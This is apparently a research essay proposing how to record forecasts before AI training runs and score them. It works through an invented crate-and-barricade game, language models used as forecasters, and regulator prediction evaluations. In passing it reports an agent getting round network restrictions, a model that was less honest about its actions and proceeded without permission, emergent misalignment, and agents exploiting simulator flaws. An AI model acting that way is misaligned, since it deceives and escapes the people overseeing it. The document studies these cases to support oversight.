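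Researchers who already know their results can distort a survey by choosing which results to ask about, even if every respondent answers honestly. Suppose a project could produce 40 separate results, and experts correctly give each a 10% chance. About four will occur. If the researchers ask only about those four, the experts will look badly mistaken, with an average surprisal of 3.3 bits, because they gave each one a 10% chance. The same experts would look well calibrated if the researchers asked about all 40.

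Mixing in invented results partly solves this, because respondents can no longer assume that everything on the list happened. But the researchers still choose what to invent, and the real results will seem more surprising if the invented ones are dull than if they are wild. Researchers also can't score answers about an invented result if nobody has run the experiment, because a respondent who calls it likely may be correct. Measuring calibration would require every item on the list to come from an experiment with a known result. A team could get such items by using other groups' unpublished findings, which would also stop it from tailoring the alternatives to its own result.

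Predictions made before training avoid this kind of selection, but researchers can only ask about outcomes they have imagined. The researcher with the small transformers could ask about the starting cell of a maze because the hypothesis singled it out. Betley's team had no comparable reason to ask about enslaving humans when it first trained models to write insecure code. Beforehand, it would have needed a broader question, such as whether the models would give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

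The survey also shows only what outsiders expected. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Betley writes that the team did not expect the model to say it was misaligned, but this is a recollection. After the models rated themselves as poorly aligned, and before anyone tested whether they were, each team member could have written down the chance that the models would give harmful answers to ordinary questions. This would have taken a few minutes and shown whether the misalignment itself surprised the team or whether they had come to expect it once the models reported it.

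## How to record forecasts before a multi-agent training run

Recording expectations takes longer for a team that trains two groups of agents against each other than it would have taken Betley's team. The team has to say which version of the game it means, who is forecasting, what they know, and how judges will recognise the behaviour. The procedure below is a proposal based on the earlier cases, none of which followed all of its steps.

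In an invented example, two carriers and two guards play in a walled yard that contains six crates, four planks and a depot, which is a small enclosure with two entrances. Every agent can drag the crates and planks. A game lasts 300 moves. After each move, the carriers earn +1 for every crate in the depot and the guards lose the same amount. The agents learn by self-play for 300 million games, and the designers hope the guards will build barricades.

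### Freezing the game and describing it

The designers first finalize the simulator code, the rewards, the learning algorithm and its settings, the number of games, the random seeds, and the stopping rule. They save all this in one file and calculate its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. They publish the hash so that they can keep the file private for now and later prove that they haven't changed it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, froze their main test sets with hashes before asking any language model to forecast the training runs in them.

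Designers have to try out a simulator before they freeze it, so they need a rule for what counts as a pilot. Hofman and colleagues let researchers check a dataset for missing values before filling in the first form, but don't let them look at how the features relate to the outcome. By analogy, the designers of the depot game could steer agents by hand or let them act at random to check the physics. Once agents start learning from the reward, the designers are running a pilot and should log it.

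Next, someone writes the description that forecasters will see. A prompt in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) is a useful example. It gives the forecaster the training budget, the measure of success and the conditions that stay fixed, and asks for the result of one run, not an average over several. It also instructs the forecaster not to infer anything from the order of the information or from what is missing. People would find that last instruction hard to follow. If they read that planks slide easily but nothing about how crates slide, they will suspect that planks matter. Describing every object in the same detail reveals less.

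Vague descriptions are also a problem, because forecasters who read only that "agents can move objects" would imagine different games. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had two language models separately implement the same 66 machine-learning ideas. The results were nearly the same for 58 of them. Some of the large differences arose because an idea similarly left a choice open, such as which extra data to use, so the two models in effect ran different experiments. A colleague who gains nothing from a surprising result should check the description against the code.

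### Collecting the forecasts

Each designer fills in a form alone, before the team discusses what might happen. If a senior designer has already told everyone to expect barricades, all five forms may reflect that one person's opinion. Designers also list every pilot run and earlier version they have watched.

The organisers then recruit perhaps thirty outsiders from several institutions. Expertise in a field has been a poor guide to forecasting accuracy, so the group could include engineers who write simulators and people who are good at finding loopholes in games, as well as reinforcement-learning researchers. The outsiders can ask questions about the description, and the organisers send every answer to the whole group.

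Both groups first describe, in their own words, up to five strategies they expect and give each a probability. They see the outcome list only after submitting these answers. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were generally most accurate on multiple-choice questions, less accurate on written answers, and least accurate on numerical ones. Lucky guesses explain some of this difference, but forecasters can also infer from a list of options what the question-writer thought possible.

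The list for the depot game might look like this.

| Outcome | What the judges look for in the last million games |
|---|---|
| Plain contest | Neither team uses crates or planks to obstruct the other |
| Barricade holds | Guards block the entrances, and carriers deliver fewer than one crate per game on average |
| Barricade fails | Guards block the entrances, but carriers deliver at least one crate per game on average |
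| Crates withheld | Guards move crates out of the carriers' reach and leave the entrances open |
| Failed run | The run crashes, or the agents still behave much as they did before training |
| Something else | Anything that does not fit the other descriptions |

Forecasters say how many of the planned runs they expect to end in each outcome, and how sure they are. The list of possible outcomes includes failed runs because people easily forget them and they are hard to foresee. None of the forecasting methods that Zhao and colleagues tested could reliably tell the runs that would fail from the healthy ones, even with data from the first fifth of each run.

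The organisers put the hash, the description, the forecasts, the list and the judging rules into one record and submit it to an outside service before the first run starts. OSF and AsPredicted let researchers keep a record private until they are ready to release it, which should reassure designers who worry about competitors. But a team could submit five contradictory forecasts and release only the one that came true. To prevent that, the service would have to publish the number of records each project has submitted.

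### Running the seeds and judging the behaviour

The team then trains the agents with, say, ten different seeds. A strategy that develops in 20% of runs would have only an 11% chance of appearing in none of the ten.

Running several seeds also shows how well anyone could have forecast the result. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared language models with human experts at designing machine-learning experiments. In the transcripts they reviewed, the strongest human participants measured the variation between runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each to estimate the error that even a perfect forecaster would make. In the depot game, if barricades hold in half of a large number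 of runs with identical settings, the best possible forecast for a single run is 50%.

Two judges who have not read the forecasts watch 200 games, drawn at random from the last million of each run, and separately choose an outcome from the list. They need a threshold, because untrained agents will sometimes leave a plank across an entrance by accident. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Alignment Forecasting* when they checked fine-tuned language models for new failings such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They counted a failing as new only if the increase was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless training data produced in the same model. In the depot game, the judges could require that the guards block both entrances in at least half of the games, and far more often than untrained agents do, before counting a barricade.

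Finally, the team publishes a log of every run, including those that crashed, with each run's seed, settings, start date and outcome. Readers can then see whether a striking strategy appeared in one run out of ten or in all ten.

### What designers and outsiders can each miss

With both sets of forecasts, the team can sort each behaviour by which groups foresaw it. The team needs to define "foresaw" in the record, for example as a median probability of at least 20% within the group. The table gives an invented example of each case.

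| | Outsiders foresaw it | Outsiders missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Designers foresaw it** | Guards lay planks across the entrances. Anyone who reads the rules can see what a plank is good for. | Carriers open a barricade by swinging a plank round from one end. The designers wrote the friction code and knew that planks turn easily. |
| **Designers missed it** | Guards drag the crates to the far corner before the carriers reach them. The designers had been thinking about barricades. | Carriers shove a guard who is holding a crate into the depot. The scoring code counts the crate whoever is holding it. |

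If only the designers foresaw a behaviour, they probably knew something about the environment that the description left out. It would be misleading to call the swinging plank unpredictable, even if it surprised readers of a paper. If only the outsiders foresaw a behaviour, the rules were enough to predict it and the designers overlooked it, perhaps because they were attached to the strategy they had planned for. Without outside forecasts, the team might sincerely but wrongly report that nobody could have expected the guards to drag the crates away.

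A behaviour that both groups missed makes the stronger case for surprise, because neither knowledge of the code nor distance from the project was enough to predict it. The case is weaker than the number of forecasters suggests, though, because they may all have made the same mistake. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes fifteen practitioners who predicted the results of 50 A/B tests, experiments that compare two versions of something such as a web page. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right in 24 of the 50 cases. Yet they agreed strongly with one another. If ρ is the correlation between the answers of any two experts, the usual formula for how many independent experts n of them are worth is

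n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54) ≈ 1.8

Thirty outsiders who all miss the shoved guard may therefore provide little more evidence than two.

A threshold also discards information, so the team should publish the probabilities as well. If designers gave "crates withheld" 19% and outsiders gave it 21%, the two groups could fall on different sides of the threshold even though their forecasts are almost the same. Forecasts of 4% and 32% would fall on different sides too, but the designers' surprisal would be three bits higher than the outsiders'.

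### Rules, code or pilot runs

A behaviour that outsiders miss when they see only the rules might be easy to predict for anyone who can read the code. The organisers can test this by randomly dividing the outsiders into three groups. The first gets the rules, the second gets the rules and the simulator code, and the third gets the rules, the code and the results of every pilot. Here are two invented examples of the average chance that each group gives to "barricade fails".

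| What the group sees | If the code gives the weakness away | If only pilots reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 10% | 10% |
| Rules and code | 55% | 12% |
| Rules, code and pilot results | 60% | 55% |

In the middle column, the outsiders who saw only the rules gave a low forecast because they lacked information. In the right-hand column, people had the code but couldn't work out its consequences, which is closer to what researchers usually mean when they call a learned behaviour unpredictable. Designers normally know the code and have watched the pilots, so the fairest comparison for them is the group that sees everything, which needs the full pilot log rather than selected highlights.

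Studies of language models give some idea of how much each kind of information helps. Bansal and colleagues asked five models to predict how much an idea would change a program's score. The three strongest models were less accurate when they couldn't see the code changes, and only the best one improved when given a description and sample of the data, but most of these differences were within the margin of error. Sehwag and colleagues found that background knowledge chosen by experts raised models' scores by about three percentage points, but models often did worse with background they had written themselves.

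Results from similar runs seem to help forecasters more than code does. When Zhao and colleagues showed models related training runs, the models' error in forecasting loss curves fell by 39%. How much code helps people may depend on how long they spend reading it, and few outsiders will read thousands of lines of physics code for a one-hour survey. The organisers should therefore record each person's reading time. If nobody in the group given the code opened the files, that group's forecasts are based only on the rules.

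A fuller description of the planned run may also improve the forecasts. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) had language models forecast the results of economics experiments from the experiments' registered plans. The forecasts tended to be better when the plan was longer, but this pattern varied between models and sources, and the studies with long plans may have been easier to predict.

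### When the designers change the game

Suppose that after 120 million games of the first run, the carriers learn to push crates through a wall, and the designers want to repair the simulator. The original forecasts won't apply to the next run. If the designers fix the fault without disclosing it and keep the old forecasts, a later barricade will look like a successful prediction, even though the forecast was for the original simulator and that run was never finished.

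If a run stops because of a simulator fault, the judges should code what the agents were doing at that point before anyone repairs the fault. Pushing crates through a wall, for example, counts as "something else", and the team scores the forecasts accordingly. Forecasters need to know this rule from the start so that anyone who expects a simulator fault can put more probability on "something else". The team logs cancelled runs as cancelled.

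The team gives the repaired game a new version number and hash, then collects new forecasts. The designers forecast again, adding the abandoned run to the list of what they have seen. The original outsiders can also take part if the organisers tell them what happened, but the team needs some new outsiders who know only the new rules. Comparing the two groups of outsiders shows how much people learned from the abandoned run. For example, if the old group now gives another physics exploit a 40% chance and the new group gives it 5%, the first exploit has made the old group suspicious of the whole simulator.

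Changes that look like technical details can affect what agents learn. In hide-and-seek, for example, batch size determined whether the hiders ever learned to lock the ramps. It is simpler to require a new version for any change to the frozen file than to judge which changes matter. If a change is trivial, forecasters can confirm their earlier answers in a minute.

The team can also collect new forecasts without changing anything, for instance when the first run reaches 150 million games. It records these separately and keeps the originals.

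### Cost, incentives and leaks

Forecasting takes little time compared with running experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), specialists took an average of 9.1 minutes to predict which of two research ideas would work better, so five opinions took about 45 minutes in total. For a different set of ideas in the same paper, researchers needed an average of 103 hours to implement each one.

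Jaffe and Sherburn valued their experts' time at $119 an hour. At that rate, an hour each from thirty outsiders and five designers, plus five hours each from two judges, would cost about $5,400. Writing good questions can cost more than answering them. Sehwag and colleagues spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of expert time on their 405 questions, or about $830 and 18 hours per question. The largest expense in a project like the depot game would probably be computing time for ten seeds, but a team that can afford only one run can still record forecasts for it.

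Designers may also understate their expectations to make a result look novel. Suppose a designer privately gives the outcome "crates withheld" a 40% chance but writes 5%. If the outcome occurs, the recorded surprisal is 4.3 bits instead of 1.3. A proper scoring rule discourages this because, given the designer's 40% belief, writing 5% raises their expected surprisal on that question from 0.97 to 1.77 bits. But a small prize for accuracy will not outweigh the benefit of a famous paper.

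The outsiders' forecasts can expose the understatement, because outsiders have no paper to promote. If they gave the same outcome 40%, readers will doubt the designers' 5%. Dated design notes can also show that the designers had considered an outcome. A team that wrote a rule to stop guards taking crates out of the yard had clearly thought about that behavior. Over many projects, designers who habitually understate will also look badly calibrated, because outcomes they rate at 5% will happen more than 5% of the time. None of this will expose a designer who understates once, on a strategy that outsiders also miss. Readers should therefore treat designers' low forecasts as weaker evidence of surprise than outsiders' low forecasts.

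Forecasts can also change what the designers build. If the designers read that guards will drag the crates away, they may bolt the crates to the floor, and nobody will find out whether the forecast was right. A third party should therefore keep the outside forecasts sealed until the last run ends. Before freezing the game, designers who want warnings can ask a separate group of outsiders to review it. The designers will still know their own forecasts and may be tempted to keep training until a barricade appears, so the frozen file includes a stopping rule.

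Writing predictions down may itself help researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a version of their test in which Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while an experiment ran. It often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment. In this version it needed 1.38 times less computation to reach a given score, but the 95% interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no improvement. Any gain could also have come from the extra thinking or from Claude's wider reading.

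Forecasting before training makes leaks easier to prevent because there is no result yet to leak. Results from pilot runs can still leak through videos, shared dashboards or conversation, so the form should ask outside forecasters what they have heard. A dishonest team could train the agents secretly, then submit its "forecasts" and run the same seeds again. Start times recorded by an outside computing provider would make this harder to hide, but would not reveal runs on another machine. Jessica Hullman warns against treating preregistration as a mark of good science, and the same caution applies to a forecast record.

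Agents could learn far too many strategies to list, but one outcome can cover many of them. "Barricade fails" covers carriers who climb over the planks, pull them away or do something nobody has imagined. For unknown failings in language models, Chen and colleagues similarly suggest forecasting whether training data will cause any misalignment, instead of a particular kind. If forecasters still put 60% on "something else", their free-text answers may show how to improve the list for the next version.

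### Language models as outside forecasters

Language models could also serve as outside forecasters. They cost little to query and can read a simulator's entire code in minutes. Most research on their forecasts of AI experiments covers predictions about scores, such as which method will do better, rather than the strategies agents will learn.

Wen and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between human and AI forecasters. They asked 25 natural language processing researchers to predict which idea in each of 45 pairs, drawn from their own areas, would do better on a set of tests. Majority votes of five researchers were right for 22 pairs (48.9%), about the same as guessing. A system that combined a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a tool for searching papers was right for 29 (64.4%). Using the most accurate researcher on each topic, who can be identified only after the answers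 are known, gave 27 (60.0%).

The system reached 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs, but models without special training did no better than chance, even with the same search tool. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that small fine-tuned models could match or beat the strongest general models.

Newer general models do better than chance on a different task, predicting whether an idea will raise or lower a program's score. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 82% of the time. Its predictions shared about half of their variation with the actual changes (R² = 0.49). All five models underestimated large effects. When an idea changed the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted a change of about 1.2 standard deviations. The study did not test people, so it is unclear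 whether experts would have done better.

A model's confidence in a forecast does not always indicate how accurate the forecast is. In the natural sciences, Sehwag and colleagues found that models were right 14–26% of the time and human experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered impossible to predict without the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, but the models' accuracy stayed near 20% at every level of confidence. Vivalt found better calibration in economics, where five of the six models gave 80% confidence ranges that contained the true effect between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time. A model's confidence therefore needs testing on training runs before anyone relies on it.

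Chen and colleagues come closest to forecasting learned behaviour. Their forecasters read a set of training examples and estimated the chance that fine-tuning a given model on them would increase a failing such as deception. The researchers measured accuracy partly by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failing emerged than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast. Models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448, but they were weaker models than the other forecasters, so the low score may not mean that models find their own behaviour especially hard to predict.

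A more structured method scored 0.801. A language model rated how strongly the examples pushed toward the failing and toward misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical model then combined these ratings with how often the failing had emerged in other cases and how often the target model already showed it. When GPT-5.6 Sol combined the same four numbers itself, it ranked the cases almost as well (0.785), but its probabilities were poor. Its score on the yes-or-no version of the Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the structured method. The failing emerged in about 22% of cases, so answering 22% every time would have scored about 0.17.

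Chen and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, not reinforcement learning, and used multiple-choice questions to detect failings. Zhao and colleagues included reinforcement learning but forecast reward curves instead of behaviour. The best model scored 0.43 on a scale where 0 means no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 is perfect. The best purely numerical curve-fitting method in the main comparison scored 0.13. Even a good reward forecast would be of little use for predicting strategy in the depot game, because the carriers' reward could fall to zero if the guards built a barricade, dragged the crates away or found a fault in the scoring code.

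A model may also have already seen the result it is supposed to forecast. Researchers usually test models on results published after their training data ends, but this doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen them. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) points out that a stated cutoff does not list every document a model learned from. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore what it knows is no substitute for the model not knowing it. Restricting web searches to pages from before a certain date doesn't solve the problem either, because old pages can contain later updates. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked about 390 forecasting questions and found such leaks throughout, which made the model's forecasts look much more accurate.

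Vivalt used three checks for whether the models had already seen the results they were asked to forecast. She kept only papers that first appeared after each model's cutoff, searched for earlier mentions in talks, abstracts and news reports, and asked the models whether they recalled the results. They reported recalling none from the papers she kept, but some from papers she excluded. She does not claim that these checks rule out earlier exposure. Wen and colleagues went further by testing their system on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects. It was right on 21 of them (63.6%), but someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

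For a new training run, the organisers can avoid the problem by asking the models for their forecasts before the result exists. The record should include each model's exact version, the full prompt and any tools it could use. Vivalt found an average correlation of 97% between forecasts from repeated requests, so asking one model many times adds little. The organisers should also report the models' forecasts separately from people's, so that a hundred model forecasts do not outweigh thirty human ones.

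Even then, a model's training data may describe similar games. If the model predicts that carriers will ride on crates, the prediction may come from accounts of the 2019 box surfing rather than from reasoning about the physics of the depot game. Using such knowledge to forecast a new run is legitimate, and human outsiders may have it too. But because of it, today's models can't be used to test whether anyone could have predicted box surfing before it happened.

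## What forecast records could tell alignment researchers

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. Many worry about behaviour that appears only after training or release, when it may be too late to prevent harm. Developers who could forecast such behaviour could prepare for it. Alan Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post on the research blog of the AI governance centre GovAI, proposes a way to test how well developers can make such forecasts.

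### Predicting tests without running them

Developers test a model before releasing it, but users put it in situations that nobody tested. For example, users got GPT-4 to ignore its safety rules soon after its release. Chan therefore wants to know how well developers can predict a model's behaviour in new situations from the test results they have. In what he calls a prediction evaluation, a developer sees the results of some tests, predicts the results of others without running them, and receives a grade.

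His main example assumes a licensing system in which developers need a regulator's approval to release certain high-risk models.

1. The developer submits a model and its test results, and the regulator writes new tests of the same kind of task with more varied inputs.
2. The regulator puts the developer's staff in a monitored setting where they cannot run the new tests.
3. The regulator describes the new tests to them in detail.
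4. For each test, the regulator asks whether the model will succeed.
5. The staff hand in their yes-or-no answers.
6. The regulator compares the answers with what the model does.

If the staff's predictions are little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more tests, allow the release with extra conditions such as closer monitoring, or block release or further training until the predictions improve. Chan thinks researchers still need to work out when each response would be appropriate.

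Chan takes chance to be 50%, which is too low a standard if the model passes most of the tests. If it passes 36 out of 40, someone who answers "yes" every time scores 90%. Staff who get 34 right score 85%, which looks competent against 50% but is worse than always answering "yes". Chan also suggests a stricter standard, comparing the staff with a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and how much computation went into training it. The staff have seen the first set of results, so they should predict better than the control group. If they don't, they learned little about the model from those results.

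Chan points out that underestimating a model's abilities may do more harm than overestimating them. But if the regulator penalises underestimates more heavily, developers will exaggerate. Suppose a developer loses five points for missing an ability and one for a false alarm. If its staff think the model will succeed with probability p, they expect to lose 5p points by answering "no" and 1 − p by answering "yes". They should therefore answer "yes" whenever p is above 1/6, which means the regulator can't tell whether a "yes" means 20% or 95%.

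Chan suggests judging the staff's reasoning as well, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate. It may be simpler to ask for probabilities and grade them with a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts. The regulator can account for one kind of error being worse than the other when it decides what to do, for example by requiring safeguards against any dangerous ability with a forecast probability above 1/6.

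Chan is not sure that prediction evaluations are worth running, because a developer who doubts that its results will generalise could run a wider range of tests instead. If those also suggest that the model is safe, the developer may be justified in thinking so, even if some individual results were surprising. This is a good argument when testers can sample the conditions of real use. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 such tests in a row only about 5% of the time, so passing them all is evidence of a low failure rate, even without a forecast. But testers can't sample prompts that nobody has thought of yet, so the developer has to rely on prediction for those anyway. If the developer plans to run the extra tests regardless, writing down predictions first adds little work.

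His other doubt is that accuracy may hardly vary between developers or between models. If everyone predicts at about the level of chance, accuracy is worth measuring once but not at every release. Chen and colleagues' study of fine-tuning gives some reason for optimism, because their structured method predicted which failings would emerge much better than most language models did. This shows that accuracy varies between forecasting methods, but not that it varies between developers.

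Chan's forecasters predict the behaviour of a model that already exists, which tests how well people understand the trained model, whereas forecasts made before a run test how well they understand training. The designers of the invented depot game, in which guards try to stop carriers from delivering crates, could make both kinds of forecast. Before training, they would forecast whether the guards will build barricades. After watching the trained guards defend a depot with two entrances, they would predict what the guards will do if a third is added.

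### Specific and broad forecasts

The hide-and-seek designers apparently did not foresee that agents would ride on boxes. But it was already known in 2019 that agents might exploit some flaw in a simulator, since Lehman and colleagues had published stories of evolved creatures doing so the year before. A designer could consistently have given a 1% chance to agents riding on boxes and an 85% chance to agents exploiting some flaw. Box surfing would then have had a surprisal of 6.6 bits under the first forecast and 0.2 bits under the second, provided the judges counted the force rule as a flaw.

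A designer who expected agents to ride on boxes could have changed the force rule. A designer who expected only "some flaw" would not have known which line of code to change, but would have had reason to watch recordings from every stage and leave time for repairs.

Such general precautions matter more when agents have access to real computer systems. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Forecasters would have struggled to name the gap or the chatbot in advance, but they could have predicted that "an agent will get round a network restriction within three months" without knowing either detail. A team that gave this forecast a 30% chance would have had good reason to add a second barrier.

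Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, defend forecasting at this broader level. They would rather predict measurable outcomes, such as performance and safety, than every action. Passengers in a self-driving car, for example, only need to predict whether it will get them to their destination safely. Predicting everything the car will do would be impossible because so much depends on other drivers and pedestrians. Predicting an AI's every action might not even be desirable, since people often use AI to produce things they could not have produced themselves.

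A forecast can also be so broad that almost no result would count against it. For example, in a project with thousands of runs, some agent will almost certainly exploit some flaw. A more useful forecast would be that "at least three of the ten depot runs will end with agents exploiting a fault in the scoring code". This forecast doesn't name a strategy, but it could easily prove false.

### When a theory deserves credit

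Theories of alignment are often broad. One might be that capable agents will reliably find flaws in how people score them. When an agent does something like this, supporters may say the theory predicted it. The theory should get credit only if they recorded the forecast beforehand, the forecast could have failed, and the result was less likely under rival theories.

A likelihood ratio measures how much less probable it was. It is the probability of the result if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. By Bayes' rule,

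odds on the theory after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the rival view is that agents mostly learn what their designers intended and exploits are rare accidents. The table gives invented probabilities for three forecasts about the depot game.

| Forecast | Probability if the theory is true | Probability if the rival is true | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
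| Some agent does something its designers did not intend | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 0.20 |
| At least three of ten runs end with agents exploiting the scoring code | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.25 |
| Carriers shove a guard who is holding a crate into the depot | 2% | 0.5% | 4 | 0.98 |

A reader who starts out evenly divided between the two views should raise their confidence in the theory only from 50% to 51% if some agent does something unintended. The forecast about three runs is a much better test, because confidence should rise to 80% if it comes true and fall to 20% if it doesn't. The forecast about the guard would also raise confidence to 80% if it came true, but would barely lower it if it failed.

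This makes specific long shots easy to abuse. A theorist could make 100 of them and mention only the one that came true. If the forecasts were independent and each had the same probabilities as the one about the guard, the likelihood ratio for the whole record would be

4 × (0.98 / 0.995)⁹⁹ ≈ 0.89

One success in 100 is therefore slight evidence against the theory, though the success on its own looked like strong evidence for it. Readers can make this correction only if the theorist keeps all 100 forecasts on record.

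People who hold the rival view should supply its probabilities. If the theorist supplies them, the theorist can make the ratio as large as they like by misrepresenting that view. In this example, defenders of the rival view might say they also know that scoring code is often faulty, and give three or more exploits a 60% chance. The ratio would fall from 4 to 1.33, and a successful forecast would raise the reader's confidence to 57% instead of 80%.

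Researchers also may not be able to tell whether a forecast came from the theory. An engineer who has seen many exploits might say 80% from experience, without having heard of the theory. To check, researchers could take people who don't know the theory, explain it to a randomly chosen half, and see whether that half forecasts better.

The discussion of emergent misalignment lacked records of this kind. The survey before publication recorded what researchers in general found surprising, but not how probable the result was under each idea that people later used to explain it, so it can't show which idea deserves more credit.

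### Two readings of a poor record

If a company's staff forecast 40 training runs and seldom name the strategy the agents learn, this could be a reason for caution. Chan's proposal assumes that developers who can't predict the results of further tests probably can't predict how a model will behave in the real world either. Zhou and colleagues make a related point about control. A person who is supposed to take over from a self-driving car in difficult conditions needs enough warning that those conditions are coming.

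Alternatively, the staff may have been trying to predict the wrong thing. A club chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, and would play like a grandmaster if they could. But they can predict the result with great confidence. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−800/400)) ≈ 99%

of the available points. Similarly, a company's staff may have no idea how an agent will repair a piece of software, yet be right that it will succeed and leave everything else alone.

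The comparison with chess is only partly reassuring. Chess players can trust the 99% because ratings rest on a long record of games, and the developers of a new model have no comparable record. Predictable outcomes can also be bad, as when the club player confidently predicts their own defeat. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system that directs complaints to one of five departments. If it always chooses a wrong department, the system is useless, even though anyone can correctly predict that its next answer will be wrong.

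Choosing between the two readings requires scoring broad forecasts separately from specific ones. In a hypothetical example, the staff at each of two companies name the right strategy in only 6 of 40 runs. Before every run, they also give a 90% chance that the agents will stay within their permissions.

| | Strategy named correctly | Forecast chance of staying within permissions | Runs in which agents did so |
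|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 6 of 40 | 90% | 36 of 40 |
| Company B | 6 of 40 | 90% | 24 of 40 |

Company A's record fits the comparison with chess, because its staff know how often the agents will overstep but not what the agents will do. Knowing the rate doesn't make the agents safe, since they overstepped in four runs, one of which could have been serious. Company B's record supports caution. If each run had independently had a 90% chance of being good, the chance of so few good runs would have been less than one in a million.

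Harmless surprises, such as an unusual but permitted way of solving a task, give less reason for caution than surprises that mostly involve deception or damage. The case for less caution is stronger if broad forecasts stay accurate when the agents get new tools or become more capable, and stronger still if the staff can explain why the outcome does not depend on the agent's strategy. For example, an agent on a computer with no network connection can't email anyone, however inventive it is.

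Before training each model, developers could forecast whether it will do worse than its predecessor on a fixed set of alignment tests. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. If staff had given this a 5% chance before training, the result would be some evidence that they did not understand their training process, whereas a 40% forecast would show that they had known about the risk. Mowshowitz's account, which quotes the *Wall Street Journal*, includes the test findings but no earlier forecast.

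### Rare disasters and toy games

The outcomes that alignment researchers most want to forecast are also the hardest to score, because they are rare. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a severe incident at one in 1,000 per run, and a critic puts it at one in 100. After 100 runs without an incident, the likelihood ratio in the developer's favour is

(0.999 / 0.99)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5

A reader who started out 50% confident in the developer's figure should now be 71% confident in it. Reaching 95% would take about 325 runs without an incident. Over that many of its largest training runs, a company's models would probably change so much that the early runs would be poor evidence about the later ones.

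Forecasters could collect more cases by predicting warning signs, such as an agent trying and failing to do something forbidden. Mowshowitz argues that an attempt should count as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard stops it or the agent abandons it for strategic reasons. If attempts occur in 10% of runs, 40 runs will produce about four, which is enough to begin checking forecasts. But to estimate the chance of a disaster from the rate of attempts, forecasters also need the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is about as hard to check as the original estimate.

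Toy games have the opposite problem. Researchers can run hundreds of them, but the results may reveal little about large systems. Chan sees the same trade-off in choosing tests, since simple environments may give clearer insights that do not apply to any real deployment. The agents in the depot game start with no knowledge and learn one game. A large language model already has broad knowledge when reinforcement learning begins, and it may be able to use software tools. It may also recognise that it is being tested, which OpenAI wants developers to track, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. People who forecast the depot game well will have had no practice forecasting agents that behave differently when they detect a test.

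Some of what forecasters learn about themselves might still carry over. For instance, they might discover that they always assign too little probability to "something else". Researchers could test this by asking the same people to forecast toy games, then small language models, then large ones, and checking whether those who do well at one stage also do well at the next.

Developers already have opportunities to make the last of these comparisons. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training to assess how its models behaved. Staff could have recorded what they expected from the large run based on the smaller ones. Scoring those forecasts would have shown how well behaviour at one scale predicts behaviour at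 the next.

### What OpenAI asks for before a training run

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applies this idea before deployment, during training. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run with the most capable models. OpenAI treats full safety cases as something to work towards, because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

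According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the argument, and each could veto the run. The Indian Express adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

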